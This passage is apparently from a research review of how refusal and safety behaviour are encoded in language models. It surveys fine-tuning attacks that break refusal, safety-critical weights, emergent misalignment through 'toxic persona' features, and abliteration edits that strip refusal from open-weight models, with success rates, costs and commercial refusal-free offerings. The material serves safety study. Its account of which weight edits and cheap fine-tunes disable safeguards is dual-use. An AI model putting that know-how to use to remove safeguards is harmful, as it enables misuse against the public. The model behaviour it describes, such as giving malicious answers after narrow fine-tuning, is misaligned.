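One experiment tested whether the text or a vector controls the model when they give different goals. The task was to rearrange blocks, and in the conflict test the text specified goal A while the vector encoded goal B. The experiment compared ordinary training, in which the text and the vector always gave the same goal, with training that hid the text goal in 30% of steps, forcing the model to rely on the vector.

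| Tasks completed (%) | Ordinary training | Text goal sometimes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text and vector agree on goal A | 60.4 | 72.2 |
| Conflict, completed the text's goal | 56.2 | 1.4 |
| Conflict, completed the vector's goal | 0.4 | 67.2 |
| Text goal only | 30.4 | 1.8 |
| Vector goal only | 0.2 | 71.0 |

After ordinary training, the vector helped the model complete its task but could not direct it. Removing the vector cut success by half, but the vector alone achieved almost nothing. After the other kind of training, the vector controlled the model almost completely, so anyone who could replace it could redirect the model without changing the written instructions. The same change in training made the channel useful for both steering and hijacking, as the symmetry argument predicts. This is clearer evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the two versions had the same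 architecture. But the models had only about 32 million parameters, and the experiment did not involve refusal.

Gupta and Pignatelli suggest that developers could choose which channel to trust. A model controlled mainly by its goal vector might resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. This would work only if the attacker's text could not affect the vector. In their system, the model computes the first goal vector from a written goal, and the version in this test updates it from the text so far. An attacker who can only write text might therefore still affect the vector indirectly.

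## Fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights. If refusal is fragile because it depends on a few shared directions, fine-tuning that weakens refusal should change activity along those directions, even when it wasn't designed to target them.

### How little training it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, though to a lesser extent. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with refusing, but they did not test these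 explanations.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes that safety training often mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In one experiment, making a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal phrase made it nearly as safe as a safety-trained model. If refusal depends so heavily on how an answer begins, fine-tuning can undo it just by changing the opening. This is a bottleneck in token position, and it could involve one activation direction or many.

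### Safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for a bottleneck in the weights of two Llama-2 chat models. They gave each weight w an importance score,

I = |w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L measures how badly the model predicts a set of example answers. The score estimates how much L would change if w were zero. Wei and colleagues computed it once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary answers, then picked out weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the ordinary answers. Setting less than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the attack figures may be too high.

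They also looked for safety-critical ranks. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A matrix W with 4,096 ranks can be written as a sum of 4,096 pieces,

W = u₁u₁ᵀW + … + u₄₀₉₆u₄₀₉₆ᵀW,

where the u's are unit vectors at right angles and each piece writes along only one of them. Removing fewer than 100 of these pieces per matrix, or about 2.5%, also disabled refusal with little loss of general ability. Arditi and colleagues' weight edit subtracts a single piece of this kind, with u equal to the refusal direction r in every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Wei and colleagues' pieces can point in different directions in different matrices.

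This bottleneck is in the weights, not the activations, so a person who can only send prompts cannot alter it. The set is small only relative to the whole model, since 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights.

Freezing these weights should protect the model if fine-tuning works by damaging them. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions while freezing the weights most important for safety. With ten training examples, freezing about two thirds of the model's weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, freezing the same share lowered it only from 94% to 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

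The result does not rule out a bottleneck in the activations. A component with internal values z contributes rᵀWz to the projection s onto the refusal direction. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW and z by Δz, the contribution changes by

Δs = rᵀΔW(z + Δz) + rᵀWΔz.

Freezing W removes the first term but not the second, because training can still change earlier layers and therefore z. Other components can also learn to write in the direction opposite to r. If the frozen weights contribute 4 along r and a trainable component learns to contribute −3, the total falls to 1. Refusal can then still fail because the total along r is smaller, even though the frozen weights are unchanged.

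### Following the refusal direction through training

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to distinguish several ways fine-tuning could affect a refusal direction. The length of the difference-in-means vector shows whether the contrast between harmful and harmless requests has shrunk, and its cosine similarity to the original vector shows whether the direction has rotated. Ablating the newly computed direction shows how much of the remaining refusal depends on it.

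Measuring rotation requires a stable estimate of the direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), directions computed from resampled prompts mostly had cosine similarities above 0.9, but these fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some layers of Qwen3-8B. A small apparent rotation in that model could therefore be noise.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which they counted as weakened refusal. General instruction data caused nearly all of these cases. Training on mathematics or medical questions mostly left refusal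 intact, though mathematics weakened it in OLMo-2-13B.

They computed probes and directions on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. For each, they measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests were:

d' = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation within the groups.

The table shows the median d' after fine-tuning as a percentage of its original value. For comparison, the last two rows use a probe trained from scratch on each fine-tuned model and a probe for whether a request is long, which is unrelated to harm.

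| Separation remaining (%) | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness direction, end of request | 101 | 101 |
| Refusal direction, end of template | 43 | 88 |
| Original harmfulness probe, end of template | 38 | 87 |
| New harmfulness probe, end of template | 67 | 95 |
| Length probe, end of template | 58 | 72 |

The first row is strong evidence against forgetting. A version of Ministral-8B that answered 92% of harmful requests still separated them from harmless ones at the end of the request. The separation was less complete on requests from unfamiliar datasets. In models with weakened refusal, a probe kept 84% of it at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template.

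The refusal signal changed much more, and its change was related to behaviour. Across the 138 versions, harmful answers rose more when less separation remained at the end of the template (rank correlation −0.87). The same pattern held for individual requests. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, harmful requests that the fine-tuned models answered had a median position of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. The original model's scores poorly predicted which harmful requests the fine-tuned models would answer, so fine-tuning did not simply expose requests that were already borderline.

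Some of this change is not specific to refusal, because the length probe also lost separation. Presumably, training on new answers changes the activations at the position where the model starts to write. New probes recovered part of the lost information, so fine-tuning had moved some of it to other directions without destroying it.

The timing also makes it harder to conclude that the fall in separation directly caused the weakened refusal. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median separation had fallen to 50% after 25 of 200 training steps, close to its final 45%. By then, the rate of harmful answers had risen by only 9 percentage points, out of an eventual 22. About nine tenths of the internal change had therefore occurred by step 25, compared with about two fifths of the behavioural change. A threshold effect could explain this lag, but so could a second change later in training.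 Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about the signal.

Restoring the signal would be a better test, and *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) includes an experiment close to this. Before fine-tuning, its four models refused 92–99% of harmful requests, and ablating the refusal direction cut this to 2–6%. After fine-tuning on a small number of examples had damaged refusal, the best steering intervention restored Llama's refusal rate to only 37%, down from 92% originally. Removing one direction was therefore enough to stop nearly all refusals, but steering could not fully repair the damage from fine-tuning. Part of that damage probably lies outside the refusal direction, though steering may also have failed because a fixed vector is a crude tool.

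The weight changes in the same experiments were 2.1 to 2.5 times as large along the refusal direction as along a random one, which is a real but modest bias. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 0.02% of the squared size of an update, so the refusal direction's share would still be well below 1%. Most of the rest of the update may have nothing to do with refusal. However, the small direct share does not limit the effect on s, because changes in earlier layers can alter what later layers add along r.

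### One direction for warning, repair and harm

Besides weakening refusal, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found the same effect in versions of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so emergent misalignment cannot simply be a loss of refusal. To find what training on bad advice or code had changed, they compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features on 44 test questions before and after the training. They then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity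 had risen most.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

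The feature also gave an early warning: its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared once incorrect health advice made up 25% of the data, or insecure code made up 75%. Ordinary training worked well as a repair, without any steering. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment in a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

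Wang and colleagues identified ten features with strong effects, several of them linked to sarcasm or satire, rather than one feature that controlled all bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts without stating more falsehoods, but a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates.

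In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction more simply, by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it improved many misaligned models. The cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different data were mostly above 0.8, which suggested that different kinds of bad training converge on one representation.

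Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the same year, don't require a misaligned model. They come from comparing a model's activations under a system prompt that tells it to be evil with its activations under one that tells it to be kind. A developer could therefore choose what to monitor before any harmful training. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the persona vector work found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly enough to account for emergent misalignment.

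Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether removing such a representation during training prevents emergent misalignment. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then used the differences in activations to derive a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

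Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Intervening on the same representation could thus prevent misalignment or cause it, as the symmetry argument predicts. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. This is welcome when the data is bad, but it limits the method's use because it might also stop a model from learning a useful skill.

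These persona directions partly overlap with the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities between a persona vector and the refusal direction of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. A shift in persona can therefore weaken refusal as a side effect, as happened when steering with some trait vectors.

### Does the direction transfer?

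Li and colleagues dispute that different kinds of training converge on a general misalignment direction. They point out that the datasets behind the earlier result all consisted of advice, and they repeated the comparison with code in two 32-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
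| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most informative because only the format differed, not the content. Ablation also failed to transfer. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Ablating a random direction would help show whether the insecure-code direction had been suppressing misaligned answers in the medical model or whether the intervention simply disrupted the model.

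Li and colleagues propose that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, rather than through a general direction. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's activations. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Still, the correlation was only −0.07 in the original models.

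Other evidence fits an account between these two. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads most strongly between similar tasks, such as tutoring in different subjects, whereas training that restores good behaviour works broadly across tasks. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted activations on training and test prompts in partly overlapping subspaces. Developers could probably monitor for the common forms of emergent misalignment with a few directions, but a direction found with one kind of data may not detect or repair the effects of training on another.

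### Protecting a subspace during training

If safety occupied its own small subspace, developers could block changes there and let fine-tuning alter everything else. Some defences try to do this by protecting the directions in which a model's weights changed most during safety training. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether those directions are specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024.

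Let the columns of U be the chosen directions and Δ a weight update from later fine-tuning. The update then splits into two parts,

Δ = UUᵀΔ + (I − UUᵀ)Δ,

one inside the supposed safety subspace and one outside it. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the inside part of each update.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the full updates raised mathematics accuracy from 13% to 36% and average harmfulness from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the quarter of directions that safety training had changed most preserved 35% of the gain in mathematics and 39% of the rise in harmfulness. A random subspace of the same size preserved 17% and 20%. The chosen directions therefore preserved about twice as much as random ones of both the useful and the harmful learning.

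When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture containing one-fifth harmful data and removed the part of the weight update inside the subspace, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They also compared the main directions of different weight updates. Harmful updates overlapped more with useful ones than with the changes from safety training, and no single layer separated safety from general learning. On this evidence, a defence that restricts updates in this subspace limits useful learning along with harmful learning.

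They argue that activations show the same entanglement, because harmful prompts from two datasets did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with mathematics prompts. This part of the argument is weaker, because the measure can miss a single important direction. If two sets of activations each have 100 main directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is 0.99, even if the remaining direction controls refusal. Reblitz-Richardson had found OLMo-3's refusal direction among the directions with the least variance, where this kind of measure would probably miss it.

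Ponkshe and colleagues say that their findings are compatible with steering. A direction can control refusal in one version of a model without being used only for safety or remaining stable through further training. A developer who wants to protect refusal would then do better to monitor refusal-related activations during training than to restrict changes to part of the weights. Nadaf's experiment supports this distinction. Removing the persona subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. As with the frozen weights, training could still affect the direction through changes that the intervention didn't block.

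*RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes protecting the geometry of refusal in the activations while the model learns a task in other directions. Cao and colleagues found that most of the mathematics and medical training left the refusal signal largely intact, which gives some reason to think this is possible. But the failed steering repair in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* suggests that preserving one direction may not preserve refusal. Defences against fine-tuning also do not necessarily stop people who edit the weights directly. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with defences designed for fine-tuning attacks, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

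## Refusal removal in released open-weight models

Developers can remove refusals from an open-weight model by editing its weights directly, which is quicker than fine-tuning. They call this abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) traces the term to a programmer known as FailSpy. The original edit removed one refusal direction from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Programmers have since published automated tools and several other kinds of edit, partly because the original seemed to work less well on newer models. If newer models do resist it, their refusal may be less centralized than that of the 2023 and 2024 models used in most laboratory studies, though other explanations are possible.

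### What each edit assumes about refusal

The standard edit is based on the assumption that refusal uses one direction and that difference-in-means finds it. However, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations also contains anything else that separates the two kinds of prompts, and removing that direction changes the magnitude of the weights. A refined version still uses a single direction, but first removes the part that overlaps with the average harmless activation, and restores the magnitude of the weights after the edit. Other edits remove several directions found by grouping harmful prompts, as Piras and colleagues did, on the assumption that refusal occupies a small subspace.

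Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) doesn't assume any particular direction. For each matrix W that it edits, it searches for a change Δ such that

(W + Δ)z ≈ Wz for harmless prompts,

while the outputs for harmful prompts move towards those for harmless ones. The change can affect dozens of dimensions of a matrix's output, compared with at most six for the direction-based edits in the main comparison below. ARA can therefore remove any refusal signal that the edited matrices carry, up to that limit, whether the signal lies along one direction or twenty.

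Direction-based edits also depend on a good estimate of the direction. Petrov varied the harmless prompts that were compared with harmful ones to estimate it in a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. When the harmless prompts were about unrelated subjects, the edit removed all ten refusals in a short test. When they covered the same subjects as the harmful prompts, which should isolate refusal better, at least nine of the ten refusals remained.

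Petrov attributes the failure to length, because matching the subjects makes the difference between the averages about ten times smaller. But the standard edit rescales the direction to length one, so its original length should not matter. The smaller difference could still matter because it is harder to estimate accurately. Matching may also subtract the model's recognition of a dangerous subject, which refusal may rely on.

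### Five pairs of older and newer models

The developer of ARA reported that directional methods easily edited older models but tended to be "woefully inadequate" for the latest generation. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. The newest model was Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026.

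Every method had the same search budget and the same cap on how far it could shift the model's answers to harmless prompts. Young measured the shift by comparing the original model's probabilities for the first token of an answer, P, with the edited model's, Q:

D = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i)).

This number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing has changed, and its average over the harmless prompts could not exceed 0.1. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an edit that changes them to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.04, while a change to 0.7 and 0.3 gives about 0.12, which is over the limit.

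Young selected the edit within the cap that left the fewest refusals on a set of development prompts, then tested it on 972 other harmful prompts. WildGuard, an automatic judge that was not used in the search, classified which answers were refusals. The table gives the share of prompts that each model still refused, with the older release first.

| Prompts refused (%), older → newer | Unedited | One direction | One direction, refined | Several directions | ARA |
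|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
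| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

On average across the direction-based edits, the newer model in a pair kept from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more refusal than the older one. After ARA, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. In the four pairs of larger models, no newer release kept more refusal than the older one under every method. An auditor who tested only one pair could have concluded either that newer models resist directional edits, from the OLMo pair, or that they don't, from the Mistral pair.

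On the small Qwen pair, Young also tried removing a direction derived from refusal words with the Jacobian lens. This lowered refusal by 20 points in the older model and 15 in the newer one, much less than most of the other edits did. Most refusals in both models therefore persist without that direction. They might still pass through the shared workspace, because the lens identifies the workspace's contents only approximately.

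### Stricter models, different prompts and chance

Some of the increases reflect models that refused more to begin with. Qwen3.8-27B refused 13 points more than its predecessor before any edit and 11 points more, on average, after the direction-based edits, so removal was no harder relative to each model's starting point. The newer Mistral model started 18 points above the older one and ended about level with it, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. The OLMo models were the only pair that started level and ended far apart.

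The Gemma result depends on which prompts Young used. Of the 972, 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection that Young had compiled, and the others came from four public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than the older one, but 6.8 points fewer of the public prompts. The overall difference,

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7 points,

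describes neither group. A test with a different mixture of prompts could have found that the newer Gemma was easier to edit.

Chance also affects the search, and Young ran it only once per method on each larger model. Young ran every search twice on the small Qwen pair, and the second run typically changed the remaining refusal by 9 points, and by 25 at most. The 14-point gap that ARA had left between the two small models disappeared in the second run. From these repeats, Young estimated that a single result has a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2 ≈ 13. Differences of up to about 26 points could therefore be due to chance, and only 5 of the 16 comparisons between larger models differed by more than that.

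The extremes for ARA are therefore the least reliable numbers in the study. The 34-point increase in Qwen is especially doubtful, because someone else's published version of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the same method, refused 26% of the prompts instead of 40%. Young also repeated the analysis assuming that chance matters less when refusal is close to 0 or 100%. The increase in OLMo after direction-based edits was the only difference between older and newer models that stood out under both assumptions.

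Nobody has checked WildGuard's verdicts against human ratings of edited models' answers. Such answers often comply but add warnings, so a judge can mistake them for refusals. WildGuard and a simple search for refusal phrases agreed well on the unedited models but much less on the edited ones, and nobody can tell which was right without human ratings. OLMo raises a further concern because its developer also made WildGuard, and both OLMo models had trained on about 50,000 prompts from a dataset used to train WildGuard. But a second judge from a different developer found a 32-point increase in OLMo, close to WildGuard's 37.

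### Why the newer OLMo might resist directional edits

Refusal may use more directions in Olmo-3.1-32B than in its predecessor. In research that Young cites, training a much smaller OLMo model on more varied refusal openings spread the related activation changes over more dimensions and made a single-direction edit less effective. But Young did not measure how many dimensions refusal uses in any of the models, and several other differences between releases could have the same effect.

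One is architecture. Both OLMo and both Gemma models normalize the output y of each attention block and MLP before adding it to the residual stream. This step divides y by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. An edit can remove y's component along the refusal direction r, but unequal gains can bring part of it back. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8), the output y = (4, −3) has no component along r. Ignoring the division by overall size, gains of 2 and 1 change y to (8, −3), whose component along r is 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The edit is then incomplete even if refusal depends on only one direction.

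When Young corrected the refined one-direction edit for these gains, refusal fell further in all four models, by 20 points in Gemma-4-31B and by 3 to 8 points in the others. The gap between the two OLMo models narrowed only from 61 to 57 points, so this leak explains little of the newer model's resistance to the refined edit.

Self-repair is another possibility. In earlier research on other models, later layers sometimes took over part of a disabled component's work. A model that does this more would keep more refusal after the same edit, even if it ordinarily used only one direction. This backup would also make the model less dependent on a bottleneck. Young did not measure self-repair either. The models in each pair also differ in safety training, and some pairs differ in size, depth and type of attention, so release dates alone cannot explain the results.

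### Less centralized but still removable

Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two signals, s₁ and s₂, exceeds 2, and a harmful request gives 5 for both. Removing the direction for s₁ leaves s₂ at 5, so the model still refuses. An edit that makes harmful requests produce the same outputs as harmless ones lowers both signals. Spreading refusal over a few directions could therefore stop the simpler edits but not one that can change dozens of dimensions.

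Olmo-3.1-32B fits this description better than any other model in the study. It refused 68% of the prompts after the standard one-direction edit and 65% after the refined version, but 42% after several directions were removed and 11% after ARA. The hijacking claim would lead one to expect that its refusal is less concentrated. If so, the model is harder to attack with a given method, but most of this protection disappears once the attacker switches to a more flexible one, which anyone with the weights can do.

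Results on other models in the study are harder to explain by the number of directions removed. On Gemma-4-31B, the standard edit failed completely, while ARA reduced refusal to 0.6%. But the refined edit, which also removes only one direction, more than halved refusal, so the gap between the standard edit and ARA is not strong evidence that the model uses many directions. The two one-direction edits also differed on Qwen2.5-32B, leaving it refusing 47% and 4% of the prompts. How an edit estimates and removes a direction can evidently matter more than how many directions it removes. On Qwen3.8-27B, the refined edit even worked better than ARA.

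ARA also differs from the other methods in its objective and search, so Young cautions that its successes cannot show whether refusal has spread over more dimensions in newer models.

A failed edit is also poor evidence that a model is secure. Young tested eight edited versions that other people had published of five of the models, and four of them refused less than Young's own best edit. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's edit, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. These four departed further from the original models' answers to harmless prompts, but their average scores on capability tests changed by no more than a point. The refusal rates in the table are therefore what remained after a limited search, and a more persistent attacker could lower them. Searching longer would take little computing, since Young's search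 took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for ARA on a single data-centre processor.

### What the edits do to capability

Across the 42 models that Young edited in the main experiments, average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Scores on individual tests sometimes fell much further. For example, ARA lowered OLMo-2-32B's score on one programming test by 13 points. The largest drop came from the correction for the gains, which lowered Gemma-4-31B's average by 21 points.

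Limiting the shift in the first token's probabilities on harmless answers did not prevent these losses, because an edit can leave the start of an answer almost unchanged and still disrupt the rest. The size of that shift had no correlation with the loss of capability. A measure based on whole answers tracked the loss better, with a rank correlation of −0.48.

An earlier comparison, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), covered a wider range of architectures. It tested four public tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Only one tool worked on all 16. Young gave 100 harmful prompts to eight of the models edited with that tool, and each model still refused between 2 and 54 of them. Zephyr-7B refused the fewest, but its developers had trained it without explicit attention to safety, so it may have had little refusal to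 remove.

The two models that kept the most refusals were also the two whose answers to harmless prompts had shifted most, so more drastic edits did not remove refusals more completely. The exact refusal counts are uncertain because each came from a single run and relied on a search for refusal phrases. In a separate check, that search classed 72% of answers to harmful prompts as compliant, while a trained classifier classed 96% of them as compliant.

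Young compared how refusal-removal tools affected capability in three models, and mathematics scores varied most. In Yi-1.5-9B, one tool lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 70.9% to 52.1%, the largest loss in the comparison, while another raised it to 72.4%, the largest gain. Young suggests that refusal may overlap with mathematical reasoning inside the model, in which case removing refusal would damage that reasoning. The second tool's result is evidence that the loss is avoidable, but the paper doesn't give refusal counts for that tool, so it may have preserved mathematics only because it removed less refusal.

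An edited model can also comply with a request but give a useless answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In Young's own tests, a separate classifier rated about three quarters of the larger edited models' non-refusals as harmful. The length limit cut off about two thirds of all non-refusals, so the tests could not establish whether the full answers would have worked. Because abliteration adds no new abilities, the danger depends heavily on the original model's capabilities.

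### Models sold without refusal

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is much more capable than the models in either comparison. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic and report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit known bugs in a browser component. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of such abilities, succeeded in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but NIST's centre for AI standards also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities highly.

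In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. When a model's safeguards are this easy to bypass, abliteration adds reliability and convenience more than access. Abliteration would matter more for a model that resisted such techniques, because resistance to prompts does not protect the weights. As NIST (2026) noted about GLM-5.3's predecessor, people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it withstands jailbreak prompts. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

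On August 31, 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 after editing its weights to remove the refusal mechanism, according to Wright (2026) in the Gizmodo report *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company keeps a few limits, and its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. It sells access over the internet, so customers don't need the hardware to run a very large model or the knowledge to edit one. Because it hosts the model, the company could monitor customers or cut them off, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded.

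The company says the original model's abilities "carry over unchanged". Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) reports that the edited model scored 84.5% in the company's own run of CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had reported exactly the same score for the unedited version. The match may mean that the edit did no damage, but the scores would also match if the company had reused the original figure. An independent test of both versions would settle the question.

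Others sell similar access. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router*, a reseller's web page, lists edited GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek models from several providers. Far more edited models are free. Stokel-Walker found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. For nine of the ten models in Young's five pairs, someone else had already published a version with refusal removed.

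Hugging Face forbids models designed for gaining unauthorized access or writing malicious code. In early October it took down an edited GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations, but left up others with similar descriptions. The policy is hard to apply because the removal of refusal alone does not show what a model is for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the edit merely "turns a model into an answering machine". In response to the argument that criminals could make the edit themselves, Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, said that this was different from mass distribution.

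Some demand for such models is legitimate. Abliteration's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises to security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker in July after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Wright, called it "alarming" that US companies are selling dangerous capabilities without regulation.

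The number of edited models is a poor measure of how much harm they do. Uploaders choose their own tags, and may tag a model as abliterated when it was fine-tuned instead, or when the edit barely worked, as with the standard edit on Gemma-4-31B. The same edited model can also appear several times in different file formats. Download counts are a poor measure too, because one person or automated system may download a model many times, while a single copy can serve thousands of users. Neither count shows whether the users are novelists, security testers or criminals.

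Even confirming that an attacker used an edited model in a crime would not establish how much the edit helped, since the attacker might have succeeded with a jailbreak or the original model. To estimate the harm, investigators would need to identify which models attackers used and what they could have done without them.

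## Training experiments that spread refusal over several directions

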